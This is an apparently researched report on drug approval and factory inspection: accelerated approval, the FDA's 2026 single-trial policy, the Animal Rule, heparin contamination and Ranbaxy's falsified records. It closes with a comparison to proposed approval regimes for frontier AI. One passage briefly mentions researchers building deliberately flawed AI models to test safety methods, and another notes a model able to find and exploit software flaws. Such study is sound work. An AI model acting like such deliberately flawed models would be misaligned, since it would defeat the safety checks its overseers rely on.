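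The best-documented results are for cancer drugs. Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff reported in 2024 on 46 uses of cancer drugs that had received accelerated approval between 2013 and 2017. Confirmatory trials had shown longer survival or better quality of life for 20 of them, or 43%. Yet the FDA had converted 29 to regular approval, at least nine of them without such evidence. Companies had withdrawn ten, and seven were still undecided.

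Withdrawing an approval can take years. Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, received accelerated approval in 2011. A large confirmatory trial found no benefit in 2019, but the drug stayed on the market until 2023. Many other drugs reach patients on surrogate evidence without the conditions attached to accelerated approval. RAPS's *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology* describes a 2026 study that found that most approvals of adult cancer drugs over two decades were regular approvals, based on surrogates, for new uses of existing drugs.

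The most disputed accelerated approval of recent years was for aducanumab, Biogen's Alzheimer's drug. It clears amyloid, a protein that builds up in patients' brains. Biogen stopped two large trials in 2019 because an interim analysis predicted they would fail. A fuller dataset later showed that patients on the high dose in one trial had declined 22% more slowly than those on placebo, a difference of 0.39 points on an 18-point scale. The other trial showed no benefit. Ten of the FDA's eleven outside advisers voted against treating the favourable trial as the main evidence that the drug worked, and the eleventh was uncertain.

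In June 2021 the FDA approved aducanumab anyway, on the grounds that it reduced amyloid. According to FAS, the agency's statisticians had found no association in the trials between changes in amyloid and how patients fared. Three of the advisers resigned. The drug cost $56,000 a year, and Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, agreed to cover it only for patients in approved trials. Biogen abandoned the drug in 2024 and ended the confirmatory trial before it produced a result.

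Lecanemab, another drug that clears amyloid, later slowed decline by 27% in a trial of about 1,800 people, and the FDA gave it regular approval in 2023. The difference was again small, 0.45 points on the same scale, and specialists disagree about whether patients would notice it. The FDA's guess that clearing amyloid can help now looks more reasonable than it did in 2021, but earlier drugs had acted on amyloid without slowing decline. Nobody will now find out whether aducanumab itself was worth taking.

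### The FDA's evidence standard in 2026

The FDA has traditionally expected two convincing trials before approving a drug. In February 2026 its commissioner, Martin Makary, and its head of biological products, Vinay Prasad, announced in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* that the agency would by default accept one adequate and well-controlled study together with confirmatory evidence. That evidence might come from laboratory work on how the drug acts, animal studies, related drugs or patients' medical records.

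They concede that a second trial makes it less likely that a useless drug will pass by luck. By the usual standard, the chance is 250 in 10,000 with one trial and about 6 in 10,000 with two. But they argue that companies now understand their drugs much better and seldom test inert substances. They also estimate that one such trial costs $30 million to $150 million.

The loss of protection depends on how many of the tested drugs work. Suppose companies test 1,000 drugs, and each trial detects a working drug 90% of the time. If 100 of the drugs work, 90 of them will pass one trial, along with about 22 useless ones, so a fifth of the drugs that pass will be useless. A second trial would bring that share below 1%. If 500 of the drugs work, only about 3% of those that pass a single trial will be useless.

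A second trial doesn't fix a bad endpoint, however. Two trials that counted extra heartbeats would both have favoured flecainide. Prasad and Makary agree that repeating a badly designed study doesn't make it sound, and they say the FDA may still ask for two trials when the outcome is a surrogate or the drug's mechanism is unclear. But mechanism also counts as confirmatory evidence, and cardiologists in the 1980s thought they understood the mechanism of sudden death. In the article's own example, the surrogate did prove reliable. The FDA approved the leukaemia drug imatinib in 2001 because it improved blood counts, and national statistics later showed a dramatic fall in deaths.

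The FDA set out the policy in more detail in June 2026, in a revised draft of *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products*. A company with one trial will generally have to show either that the trial is "highly persuasive" or that the confirmatory evidence is strong, according to Latham & Watkins' *FDA Revises Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026). Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026) says the confirmatory evidence has to substitute for a second trial. In the draft, the agency prefers clinical endpoints where possible and warns that the usual statistical threshold may be too lenient for a drug that seemed unlikely to work before the trial, which is the problem in the 100-drug example.

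How much the draft guidance changes is debatable. AMR.Solutions (2026), a newsletter on antibiotic development, argues that it clarifies a long-standing principle. Kaplan (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, found that the most common number of studies behind a new drug had already fallen to one in 2017. Even so, former senior officials had concerns about how the agency developed and announced the policy, according to Al-Faruque (2026) in *Experts react to FDA’s shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs*. The legal requirement of "substantial evidence" has not changed, and new leadership could revise the draft. Makary resigned in May, and Bascom and Cooper (2026), in *HHS names new acting FDA commissioner*, report that the agency is on its second acting commissioner since then.

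Some genetic faults are so rare that even one ordinary trial is impossible. In 2025, a team in Philadelphia designed a treatment for a single baby with a dangerous liver disorder. That November, Makary and Prasad proposed a "plausible mechanism" route for such treatments, and Arnold & Porter's *FDA Advances a "Plausible Mechanism" Framework for Rare Disease Drug Development* (2026) dates the draft guidance to 23 February 2026. Under Makary and Prasad's proposal, developers should know the genetic cause of the disease, aim the treatment at it, and know how the disease progresses without treatment. They should then show that the treatment reached its target and that patients improved. Success in several patients in a row could support approval, even if each received a slightly different version.

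This can be convincing when untreated patients nearly always get worse. It would have been useless for the heart-rhythm drugs. More than 96% of the patients on placebo survived the trial, so a doctor who saw a treated patient survive would have learned almost nothing. Critics have mostly complained that the route is vague, and BioSpace's *FDA’s One Trial Policy Not a Revolution but a Potentially Risky Evolution* says many questions remained after the draft guidance came out. In October the FDA followed the guidance with a broader plan for reviewing rare disease drugs.

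### The Animal Rule

With anthrax, researchers can't ethically run an efficacy trial of any size. Nobody may deliberately infect volunteers with a disease that often kills, and natural cases of the inhaled form are too rare to study. In 2001 somebody posted anthrax spores to American journalists and politicians, and 22 people fell ill, five of whom died. The FDA had proposed a rule for such threats in 1999 and put it into force in 2002. Under the Animal Rule, it can approve a drug for a lethal or permanently disabling condition on the strength of animal efficacy studies if four conditions hold:

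- Scientists understand reasonably well how the toxic agent does its damage and how the product prevents it.
- The product works in more than one animal species whose response should predict the human one. A single species is enough if researchers have characterised it well as a model for people.
- The animal studies measure something clearly related to the benefit people want, generally survival or the prevention of serious illness.
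- Data from animals and people allow the company to choose a dose that should work in people.

A company can't use the rule if human efficacy trials are ethical and feasible, or if the drug could qualify for accelerated approval.

In December 2012 the FDA approved raxibacumab for inhaled anthrax under this rule. Anthrax bacteria release toxins that enter cells with the help of a protein called protective antigen. Raxibacumab is an antibody that binds to this protein and so keeps the toxins out. Researchers exposed rabbits and monkeys to many times the usual lethal dose of spores, waited for signs of infection, and then randomly assigned each animal to the antibody or a placebo:

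| Animal | Survived with raxibacumab | Survived with placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Rabbits | 8 of 18 (44%) | 0 of 18 |
| Monkeys | 9 of 14 (64%) | 0 of 12 |

These differences are very unlikely to be due to chance. But doctors would also give an anthrax patient antibiotics, so they need to know how much the antibody adds. In another experiment, 65% of rabbits survived with an antibiotic alone and 82% with the antibiotic and the antibody together. The difference is encouraging but could still be due to chance.

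The Animal Rule lets animal studies replace human evidence of efficacy, but the company still has to test safety in people. Raxibacumab was given to 326 healthy volunteers. Their side effects were mostly mild, such as rashes and itching, and their blood contained at least as much of the antibody as had protected the animals. A rare harm could easily go undetected in a group of that size, as the Eprex cases showed, and sick patients might react differently from healthy ones.

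The company must tell patients that the efficacy evidence comes from animals and be ready to study the drug in people if an attack makes that possible. The FDA can also restrict distribution.

GMP applies in full to these products, and it arguably matters more than usual because governments may store them for years and then give them to thousands of people within days. Doctors have some chance of noticing a weak batch of a blood pressure drug, but patients' responses can't reveal a weak batch of an anthrax drug until there is an emergency. Until then, potency tests on the stored vials and records of how the company made them are the only assurance that the stockpile matches what the animals received.

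### Do the animal results carry over?

Many treatments that worked in animals have failed in people. For example, many drugs that cured mice of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, did nothing for patients.

One drug approved under the Animal Rule, tecovirimat, has since had something close to a human test. The FDA approved it for smallpox in 2018, partly because it kept most monkeys alive after infection with the related virus that causes mpox, while untreated monkeys died. In a randomised trial of 597 people with mpox in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, tecovirimat did not heal skin lesions any faster than a placebo. The trial doesn't show that the drug would fail against smallpox, which is far deadlier, and too few patients died for researchers to learn much about survival. But many doctors had expected better because of the animal results, and the trial is a reason to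 be less confident in the smallpox stockpile.

Anthrax is a more favourable case. The rabbits and monkeys had the same infection as a human patient, the toxin works in much the same way in all three, and the studies counted deaths. The heart-rhythm drugs had a plausible mechanism and good results on a heart monitor, but no comparable evidence on survival. The Animal Rule requires both an explanation of how the product works and evidence of a real outcome in animals, such as survival, which gives regulators some chance of catching a mistaken theory before approval.

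Defenders of the rule argue that the alternative is to face an attack with no efficacy evidence. Suppose half of the patients in an attack would die even with antibiotics, and an antibody has a one in three chance of preventing a fifth of those deaths. Giving the antibody to 1,000 patients would save about 33 lives on average, which justifies using it if it is as safe in sick people as it was in the volunteers. But the same money might save more people by getting antibiotics to them sooner, so the expected benefit alone doesn't justify buying the antibody.

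This is the drug approval route closest to the position of AI developers who worry about harms too severe to cause on purpose. Researchers who build deliberately flawed AI models to test safety methods use them roughly as anthrax researchers use infected rabbits. But these researchers have a harder time meeting the rule's first two conditions. Microbiologists understand anthrax toxin better than anyone yet understands how a dangerous model would cause a catastrophe, and nobody yet knows how closely a model made flawed on purpose resembles one that became dangerous by accident.

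## Heparin and Ranbaxy: factory inspection across borders

Surgeons and kidney specialists have used heparin, a blood thinner, since the 1930s, and doctors don't doubt that it works. But in late 2007, American patients began having severe reactions to it. Somebody had diluted the raw material with a cheap imitation, and the FDA had never inspected the Chinese plant that refined it.

### From pig intestines to dialysis clinics

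Heparin comes from the lining of pig intestines, and more than half of the world's finished supply starts in China. An investigation by the US Congress's audit office, GAO's *Response to Heparin Contamination Helped Protect Public Health* (2010), describes the supply chain:

| Stage | What happens there | FDA inspection before 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Village workshops | Workers process the intestines | Not usually |
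| Consolidators | Dealers buy heparin from many workshops and mix it | Not usually |
| Changzhou SPL, the Chinese plant of an American firm | Technicians refine crude heparin into the active ingredient | Never |
| Baxter, in the United States | Workers make the finished injection | Subject to routine inspection |

In 2007 a virus killed many Chinese pigs, and the cost of heparin more than doubled between May and November. Heparin cost almost 100 times as much to make as the adulterant, oversulfated chondroitin sulfate (OSCS), according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Heparin* (2012). One industry insider estimated that the sellers made between $1 million and $3 million from OSCS.

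Ordinary chondroitin sulfate is an inexpensive natural product that people take for arthritis. OSCS is chondroitin sulfate with extra sulfate groups added, which make it behave more like heparin. OSCS doesn't occur in nature, and *A New Approach for Heparin Standardization* says this is why investigators concluded that the contamination was deliberate.

The standard test measured how well a sample stopped blood from clotting. *Tools for the Quality Control of Pharmaceutical Heparin* explains that the test relied on the assumption that any contaminant would weaken the sample. If a dealer replaces a fifth of the heparin with chalk, the potency falls by a fifth. But OSCS also slows clotting. If it were half as potent as heparin, the same substitution would lower the potency by only a tenth, and a manufacturer could make up the difference with slightly more powder in each vial. The Cutter tests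 had sampled too little vaccine, but laboratories could have tested every vial of heparin for clotting and still missed the OSCS.

### Why the FDA had not inspected the plant

Changzhou SPL began supplying Baxter in 2004. The FDA would normally have inspected the plant first but didn't, because reviewers looked up the inspection records of a plant with a similar name, an official explained in The Pharma Letter's *FDA says clerical mix-up led to heparin plant inspection failure* (2008). Baxter relied on another company's earlier assessment and did not do its own audit until 2007. The Chinese authorities classified the site as a chemical plant, so their drug regulator probably didn't supervise it either.

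The missed visit was part of a wider shortage of inspections. *Grassley says hold on imported blood thinner component underscores questions about FDA*, from Senator Grassley's office, criticized the FDA for inspecting only 11 drug plants in China in 2007, though hundreds if not thousands were making ingredients for American medicines.

Janet Woodcock, who ran the FDA's drug centre, told Congress that inspecting this one plant would not have prevented the problem, because contaminated heparin had also come through other suppliers. BioPharm International reports that Baxter's chief executive said the contamination happened further up the supply chain. Woodcock was probably right about the OSCS itself. The earliest contaminated material that companies later found in their stored samples dated from 2006, so there may have been none to find in 2004, and the standard test would not have detected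 it anyway.

An inspector might still have noticed that the plant had too little information about its raw material. When the FDA did inspect the plant in 2008, it found weak controls on incoming supplies. Its warning letter said there was "no assurance" that the plant's processing steps could remove impurities, which is a failure of process validation. Another heparin company had set up a system in 2003 to trace its crude heparin and was already using one of the two tests that the FDA later required. The Senate Finance Committee (2008) wrote that this company appeared to have avoided contamination. This is only one company, but its experience suggests that traceable supplies and a more specific test would have protected patients better than a single visit to Changzhou.

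Nobody has identified who adulterated the heparin. *Crude Heparin Preparations Unveil the Presence of Structurally Diverse Oversulfated Contaminants*, a later laboratory study, found that the adulteration happened in the first steps of production, before the material reached a plant like Changzhou SPL. Two consolidators refused to give FDA inspectors full access, and one would not let them see its laboratory or records. Chinese officials denied that the contamination had happened in China and declined a request that would have allowed a joint criminal investigation.

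### How patients' reactions exposed the contamination

In the first week of January 2008, American health officials received reports of severe allergic reactions among dialysis patients. They first suspected the dialysis equipment. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) then compared 21 dialysis centres that had reported reactions with 23 that had not. *Outbreak of Adverse Reactions Associated with Contaminated Heparin* (Blossom et al., 2008) reports that all 21 had used Baxter's heparin, compared with only one of the other 23. According to NEJM Clinician, investigators had lot information for 130 reactions, and in 98.5% of these the centre had contaminated heparin in stock that the patient could have received.

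FDA chemists and university scientists took until mid-March to find out what was in the vials. They used several methods, including nuclear magnetic resonance, which places a sample in a strong magnetic field and records how its hydrogen nuclei respond. The response depends on the atoms around the nuclei, and OSCS produces a signal that pure heparin does not.

Researchers also worked out how OSCS could cause the reactions. It activates an enzyme in the blood that leads to the release of bradykinin, which widens blood vessels and lowers blood pressure. *The effect of increasing the sulfation level of chondroitin sulfate* reports that a drug that blocks bradykinin prevented this fall in blood pressure in rats and pigs given OSCS.

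Baxter wanted to recall nearly all its heparin in early February. The FDA asked it to wait, because Baxter supplied about half the American market and patients still needed the drug for surgery and dialysis. Unlike homeopathic teething tablets, which parents could stop buying, heparin was so useful that removing it could also have killed people. For about three weeks, the agency advised doctors who had only Baxter's product to use the lowest necessary dose and give it slowly. Baxter recalled its vials once the other main supplier could cover the shortfall.

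The number of deaths is uncertain. *Heparins Sourced From Bovine and Porcine Mucosa Gain Exclusive Monographs* gives 81 deaths and 785 reports of serious reactions. Brennan (2016), in *FDA Warns Chinese Heparin Manufacturer, Reigniting Questions of Contamination*, puts the American deaths at nearly 150, and *Heparin Mimetics* gives 246. The highest figure counts recorded deaths among patients who had received heparin during the period, many of whom were already very ill.

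The FDA reviewed 94 reports of deaths it had received in the first three months of 2008. It judged heparin a "probable or likely" cause of three of the deaths, but could not tell whether even those patients had received contaminated vials. Only 13 of the 94 reports gave a lot number. Both three and 246 are therefore poor estimates of the death toll. The rise in reactions is much clearer, with reports of 176 adverse events from February 2008 compared with 13 from February 2007.

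Most people who received contaminated heparin had no reported reaction, so a hospital could use it without anyone noticing. In *Contaminated Heparin and Outcomes after Cardiac Surgery*, Kaiser, Ben Abdallah and colleagues (2014) write that millions of Americans probably received some. At least ten countries found the contaminant OSCS in their heparin, but only the United States and Germany noticed a rise in reactions. One researcher suggested to GAO that American doctors made a dangerous fall in blood pressure more likely because they tend to give a large dose quickly.

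American standards now require two tests that can detect OSCS. By June 2010 the FDA had collected 141 samples of imported heparin and found the adulterant in three.

### How a generic drug borrows trial evidence

Heparin's supply chain failed in places that inspectors rarely saw. At Ranbaxy, an Indian drug company, the problem was in records it gave to the FDA.

Ranbaxy made generic drugs, which are copies of medicines whose patents have usually expired. The maker of a generic shows that the copy has the same active ingredient, strength and form as the original, and that it is bioequivalent, meaning that a similar amount of the drug reaches the blood at a similar rate. The maker doesn't repeat the original's trials.

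For most tablets, a few dozen healthy volunteers take the original and the copy on separate occasions. Researchers draw blood repeatedly after each dose and plot the drug's concentration over time. The area under the curve shows how much of the drug the body absorbed, and the peak depends partly on how quickly. For both measures, they divide the copy's average by the original's and calculate a 90% confidence interval for the ratio. The whole interval normally has to lie between 80% and 125%.

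In an invented example, a copy whose absorption is 95% of the original's, with an interval from 89% to 101%, passes, while one at 88%, with an interval from 79% to 98%, fails because its interval extends below the 80% limit. The rule does not allow companies to sell tablets with a fifth less drug, though it is sometimes misread that way. A copy that really delivered 80% would almost always fail, because about half of its interval would be below the limit.

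The case for a generic therefore depends on three pieces of evidence. Trials showed that the original drug helps patients, the volunteer study showed that the copy produces similar levels in the blood, and factory records show that the tablets on sale match the ones the volunteers took. If a company invents its records, the original trials are still valid, but nobody knows whether they apply to its tablets.

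### What Ranbaxy falsified

Dinesh Thakur was Ranbaxy's director of research information and project management, according to *Ranbaxy Settlement Signals Expansion of FCA Actions against Generic Drug Manufacturers*. In 2004 his superior asked him to check the data behind the company's drug applications, and he concluded that staff had made much of it up. He resigned and in 2005 began writing to the FDA. He later sued Ranbaxy under the False Claims Act, which lets private citizens sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of any money recovered.

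FDA inspectors visited Ranbaxy's plants at Paonta Sahib and Dewas in 2006 and found serious faults, including incomplete test records. In 2008 the agency blocked more than 30 of the company's drugs at the border. In 2009 it announced that the Paonta Sahib plant had falsified data in drug applications, and it stopped reviewing applications that relied on the plant's data.

Some of the false statements concerned stability tests, which show how long a medicine keeps its strength. A company stores tablets under controlled conditions and tests them after, say, three, six and nine months. Ranbaxy's staff tested some batches weeks or months after the dates in the company's reports to the FDA. They also did some tests on the same day, or within a few days of each other, when the tests should have been months apart. The reports made it look as if the company had followed the schedule, so inspectors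 needed the laboratory's original records to discover the fraud. An insider also helped by telling the FDA where to look.

On 13 May 2013 Ranbaxy's American subsidiary pleaded guilty to seven felony charges, according to *Ranbaxy Resolves Criminal and Civil Charges Through Record Settlement* (Florence, Luce and colleagues, 2013). It admitted selling adulterated drugs from the two plants, failing to file required reports and making false statements. *Ranbaxy to Pay $500 Million for cGMP Violations* reports that the subsidiary had kept selling an acne drug for thirteen months after the drug failed a stability test. The penalties came to $500 million, made up of a $130 million fine, a $20 million forfeiture and $350 million to settle civil claims, according to Bloomberg Law's *Generic Firm Ranbaxy Pays $500 Million To Resolve Cases Over Rx Manufacturing* (2013).

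The plea did not establish that the drugs had injured anyone, since a drug can be adulterated under the law without being defective. When the FDA blocked Ranbaxy's products in 2008, it said it had no evidence that the company had shipped defective ones. The acne drug shows that this statement was too reassuring. Harm from weak tablets is also hard to detect, because patients who get them usually stay ill and their doctors are likely to blame the disease.

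### How states share inspections

According to The Medicine Maker, the FDA listed 4,619 drug manufacturing sites at the end of fiscal year 2024, 59% of them outside the United States. The FDA carried out 972 drug quality inspections that year, about one for every five sites. Using other countries' inspectors is one way to cover more plants.

The Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S) began in 1995 and grew out of a 1970 European convention. More than fifty regulators now belong to it, including the FDA, which joined in 2011. Members work from a common guide to GMP, train inspectors together and assess an applicant's inspectorate before admitting it. They can also exchange inspection reports, but the scheme is informal and no member has to accept another's findings.

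The mutual recognition agreement between the United States and the European Union goes further. Under rules that took effect in November 2017, each side can rely on inspections the other carries out in its own territory, though either may still send its own inspectors. The FDA first assessed each EU member state's inspectorate, finishing in July 2019. After that, European importers no longer had to retest batches that American companies had made and tested in the United States. Both sides hoped to save inspectors' time for riskier plants elsewhere, such as in India and China.

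Neither arrangement obliges a regulator to accept another's view of whether a drug works. The United States and the EU were already recognising each other's inspections in 2021, when the FDA approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab. Six months later the European Medicines Agency recommended refusing it, because its experts did not think the trials had shown a benefit. The agency could have trusted an American inspector's report on how Biogen made the drug and still recommended refusal. Likewise, if states ever inspect AI developers for one another, a state could accept a foreign inspector's account of what a developer did and still doubt that the developer's safety procedure made its model safe.

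Regulators find it easier to share inspections than approvals because they have largely agreed what inspectors should look for. An approval can require a regulator to judge whether a small benefit justifies a risk, and each regulator has to defend its own decision at home.

### Surprise inspections abroad

Foreign plants, unlike American ones, have had up to 12 weeks' notice of an FDA inspection, according to Cooley's *FDA Expands Unannounced Inspections at Foreign Manufacturing Facilities* (2025). That is long enough to repair equipment, rehearse answers or tidy up records.

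The FDA had practical reasons for giving notice. Sweeney (2025), in *The FDA Drug Inspectorate Updates*, lists the need to have the right staff and records on site, to arrange travel and visas, and to get access to the plant. If an inspector needs a visa, the host government will know about the trip in advance even if the company doesn't.

The FDA began a trial of unannounced inspections in India in March 2022 and in China in July 2023. NSF's *US FDA* (2025) reports that by May 2024 the agency had made 114 inspections under the trial in India, 94 of them unannounced, and 28 in China, 16 of them unannounced. In May 2025 the FDA said it would use unannounced inspections more widely abroad and end what its commissioner called a "double standard". It also planned to clarify that inspectors should refuse hotels and transport arranged by the companies they inspect.

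In support of the change, the agency said it found serious deficiencies more than twice as often in foreign inspections as in domestic ones, even with the advance warning. This doesn't show that foreign drug plants in general are that much worse, because the figure seems to cover food and other products as well as drugs, and an agency that can visit only some foreign plants may choose the ones it already worries about.

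Miller and Zeta, in *Investing in FDA's Inspectional Enterprise*, give results from the agency's offices in the two countries, with fiscal year 2026 still unfinished:

| Office | Inspections, 2025 | Unannounced | Inspections, 2026 so far | Unannounced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 139 | 47% (about 65) | 76 | 87% (about 66) |
| China | 192 | 19% (about 36) | 114 | 61% (about 70) |

The number of surprise visits had nearly doubled in China but barely changed in India, where the percentage rose mainly because the office had made far fewer announced visits. An FDA official later said the agency made more unannounced drug inspections in the two countries in fiscal 2026 than the year before, according to RAPS's *FDA unannounced foreign inspections in China and India increased in FY 2026*.

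Unannounced inspections would have been more useful at Ranbaxy than at Changzhou SPL. Inspectors who arrive without warning have a better chance of finding that a test recorded as done at nine months was actually done the week before. At Changzhou SPL, a clotting test would not have shown them the OSCS, and the people who added it probably worked at sites that weren't on the FDA's list. Hagstrom and Mizell (2026) report in *FDA moves to expose hidden foreign drug factories, strengthen domestic production* that in July 2026 the agency proposed a rule to close a loophole that keeps some foreign makers of raw drug materials hidden from American oversight.

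Inspectors also need some power over a company that turns them away. During the heparin crisis, FDA officials believed that they usually could not stop a firm's products at the border just because it had refused an inspection. A 2012 law changed this by treating a drug as adulterated if its maker delays, limits or refuses an inspection.

### Do inspection results predict harm to patients?

*Are All Generic Drugs Created Equal?* (2025), by Joon Noh of Korea University Business School and four co-authors, is the best-known recent study of where companies make generics and how patients fare (described in Counterview, 2025). Researchers had seldom been able to compare factories in this way because supply chains are so opaque. Noh and colleagues found a new source of data on where companies made each drug, and their analysis covered 2,443 generics.

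The researchers matched each drug made in an emerging economy, usually India, with equivalent versions made in an advanced economy, usually the United States. They used the FDA's own criteria for equivalence, so they were comparing the same kind of drug in the same form. They then counted reports to the FDA of the most serious outcomes, including hospitalisation, disability and death.

According to the Kelley School of Business, generics made in India had 54% more reports of serious adverse events than their American equivalents, after the researchers allowed for sales volume and other factors. Older drugs accounted for the difference. John Gray, who co-wrote the study, suggested that as prices fall, competition to cut costs may damage quality.

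The study doesn't prove that Indian manufacturing caused the extra harm. Doctors and patients don't have to report reactions, and a report doesn't show that the drug caused the reaction. Some companies may collect and pass on complaints more diligently than others. Nobody assigned patients to a factory at random, so cheaper versions may have gone to sicker or poorer people. A 54% increase may be small in absolute terms if serious reactions to a drug are rare. Gray warned against dismissing a whole country's manufacturers: "There are good manufacturers in India, there are bad manufacturers in the U.S."

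The researchers compared countries, not plants that passed inspection with plants that failed. If a fifth of Indian plants would fail and the rest are as good as American ones, the failing plants would need about 3.7 times as many serious reports as the others for the same sales to produce a 54% gap. The published difference could mean that the failing plants are that much worse, or that some of the extra reports come from plants that would pass or from something other than manufacturing.

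A direct test would compare each plant's inspection results with later reactions to its products. This would be difficult because most plants get good results (93% worldwide, according to The Medicine Maker). The results would also have to be reliable, but after the two heparin consolidators refused inspectors full access, the FDA classified both visits as "no action indicated", the result it gives a plant where inspectors find nothing wrong.

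## Proposals to approve AI models the way drugs are approved

People who call for an "FDA for AI" usually mean drug approval, in which a company must run trials and the agency can keep the product off the market if the results don't persuade it. They rarely mean the checking of factories and their records, which was the weak point at Changzhou SPL and Ranbaxy. Academics had discussed the comparison with drug approval for years, and White House officials began arguing about it in 2026.

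### The 2026 argument in Washington

In April 2026 the AI developer Anthropic disclosed that its Mythos model could quickly find and exploit flaws in widely used software, some of them decades old. It released the model only to a handful of partner companies. In early May Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, said on Fox Business that the administration was studying an executive order under which such models would be released after being "proven safe, just like an FDA drug", according to Federal News Network's *WH ‘studying’ AI security executive order*.

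That standard requires proof and someone with the power to reject it. The draft order that leaked later that month included neither. As Görgen (2026) describes in *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal*, it let developers choose whether to give the government access to their most capable models for 90 days before launch. President Trump called off the signing on 21 May, hours before the ceremony, because he thought the order "could have been a blocker" to America's lead over China.

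He signed a narrower version, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June. It directs agencies to develop a classified way of measuring models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) then decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to these for up to 30 days before releasing them to "other trusted partners". The order states that nothing in the section containing these provisions authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

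David Sacks and Hassett's own deputy had pushed for that sentence, according to a source quoted in Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order*. Sacks had stepped down as the White House's AI czar in March but still advised the president. On the day of the signing, he answered the worry that the order could become an "FDA for AI" by pointing out that it "expressly forbids" a licensing regime, as NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026) reports.

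Sacks was right about the order's text, which requires no testing and gives no official the power to refuse a release. The test that the order sets up identifies models whose high scores for cyber capabilities deserve attention, but it doesn't measure other dangers. The order also sets no level of safety that a model has to reach.

The testing would also be secret. Görgen, writing about the May draft, objected that the FDA takes public comments on its rules, publishes its evaluations and has to defend its decisions in court, whereas intelligence agencies normally do none of this. The signed order kept the classified testing and the NSA's role. NYU Stern's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) nevertheless describes the same section as a framework on which a mandatory system could be built.

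In October Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate known for pioneering work on neural networks, called on a podcast for the kind of system that the order had disclaimed (Shibu, 2026, *He Helped Create Modern AI*). He argued that a drug company can't simply invent a medicine and sell it. It has to persuade the FDA, which takes work costing about a billion dollars, and he said AI companies should have to do at least as much (IT之家, 2026, *“AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制*). Hinton also guessed that the situation would become much worse in a year or two.

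Huxiu's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026) reports that Hinton had heard the idea discussed at a closed briefing for American senators, and that his main concern was the burden of proof. At present, developers release a model and the public finds out what is wrong with it. Hinton wants developers to produce the evidence before release and independent experts to assess it.

Hassett and Hinton both asked for evidence of outcomes, which clinical trials provide for drugs. But they asked only for proof of safety, so their proposals are closer to the 1938 drug law than to the 1962 law, which added a requirement to prove efficacy.

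### Compulsory tests joined to a veto

Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell, both at Harvard, examine the comparison between AI and drug approval in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They define "approval regulation" as a system in which a regulator makes a company test its product and then uses the results to decide whether the company may go ahead. Many rules fall short of this definition because they don't require a regulator to make that decision. For example, the European Union's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to assess, before deployment, whether the systems conform to standards, and a 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report some test results.

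Joining the two powers changes how companies behave. A company that needs approval runs more tests than it would for its own purposes, because the regulator is harder to convince than the company itself. It also has a reason to keep a good reputation, because it expects to bring its next product to the same regulator. Ranbaxy's staff falsified data even though the company had that reason too.

Carpenter (2024), in an early draft titled *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, notes that many government tests and inspections have no link to approval, the review of new products before sale. The FDA inspects food makers, for instance, but doesn't generally approve foods. Inspection and approval overlap for drugs, since applications include manufacturing data and a bad inspection can hold up an approval. Still, a government could send inspectors to check whether AI developers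 follow their safety frameworks without deciding which models they may release.

Carpenter and Ezell argue that approval regulation works for drugs because of conditions people seldom notice. Regulators can identify the product and its maker, can see that the company is developing and testing it, and know roughly what might go wrong. Frontier models only partly meet these conditions.

### What counts as one model

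Drug law defines what counts as a new drug, and the molecule stays the same for every patient. An AI model is easier to alter. A developer or customer can fine-tune it (train it further on a smaller set of data) or put it inside software that lets it use tools and carry out long tasks. Either step can change what the model can do, so the regulator has to decide whether the result is a new product.

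Carpenter's draft describes a dilemma in defining what counts as a product. A broad definition creates so many products that inspectors, spread thinly, miss dangerous ones, but a narrow definition lets dangerous models escape review. The definition also determines how widely evidence applies. Researchers can pool the experiences of thousands of patients because they all took much the same drug. An incident involving one version of a model is evidence about another version only if the two are similar enough, a problem that drug regulators call comparability.

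Sacks said that the June order should cover only models with "a meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities", such as Mythos, and not small upgrades such as the move from Anthropic's Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8. That is a sensible way to save effort, but somebody has to test an upgrade to know that it is small. Johnson & Johnson's new stabiliser for Eprex had also seemed a modest change.

### Who makes the models, and who can see them doing it

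For now, a regulator could identify most developers of frontier models. *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed proposal for approving AI models, estimates that the largest training investment in 2017 was $600,000 and that the most capable models of 2024 cost over $100 million. Training on that scale requires large data centres, so the companies that supply computing power could notice an undeclared project.

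However, cheaper methods could allow more developers to produce models. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, people anywhere can modify the model. Companies that build products on other firms' models may also make decisions that affect safety, though they usually know less about the models than the developers do. AI has few intermediaries like the doctors, pharmacists and insurers who help to police the use of drugs.

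An approval requirement would also leave a gap for foreign developers. Görgen quotes Sacks predicting in May that Chinese and other models would have advanced cyber capabilities within six months. Carpenter and Ezell agree that countries with lax rules could attract developers, but point out that with drugs the pressure was to tighten rules, as Europe moved towards the stricter American approach.

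Even where regulators can find the developers, they need enough staff to check them. Carpenter and Ezell count more than 60,000 bank examiners in American government agencies in 2022. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department unit that tests frontier models, had about 30 staff in total in 2026, according to a think tank's estimate reported by Federal News Network. It had nevertheless completed 40 evaluations. The FDA itself struggles to enforce companies' commitments to carry out follow-up studies. Five years after it approved a group of drugs in 2008, companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments.

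### Harms that nobody can list

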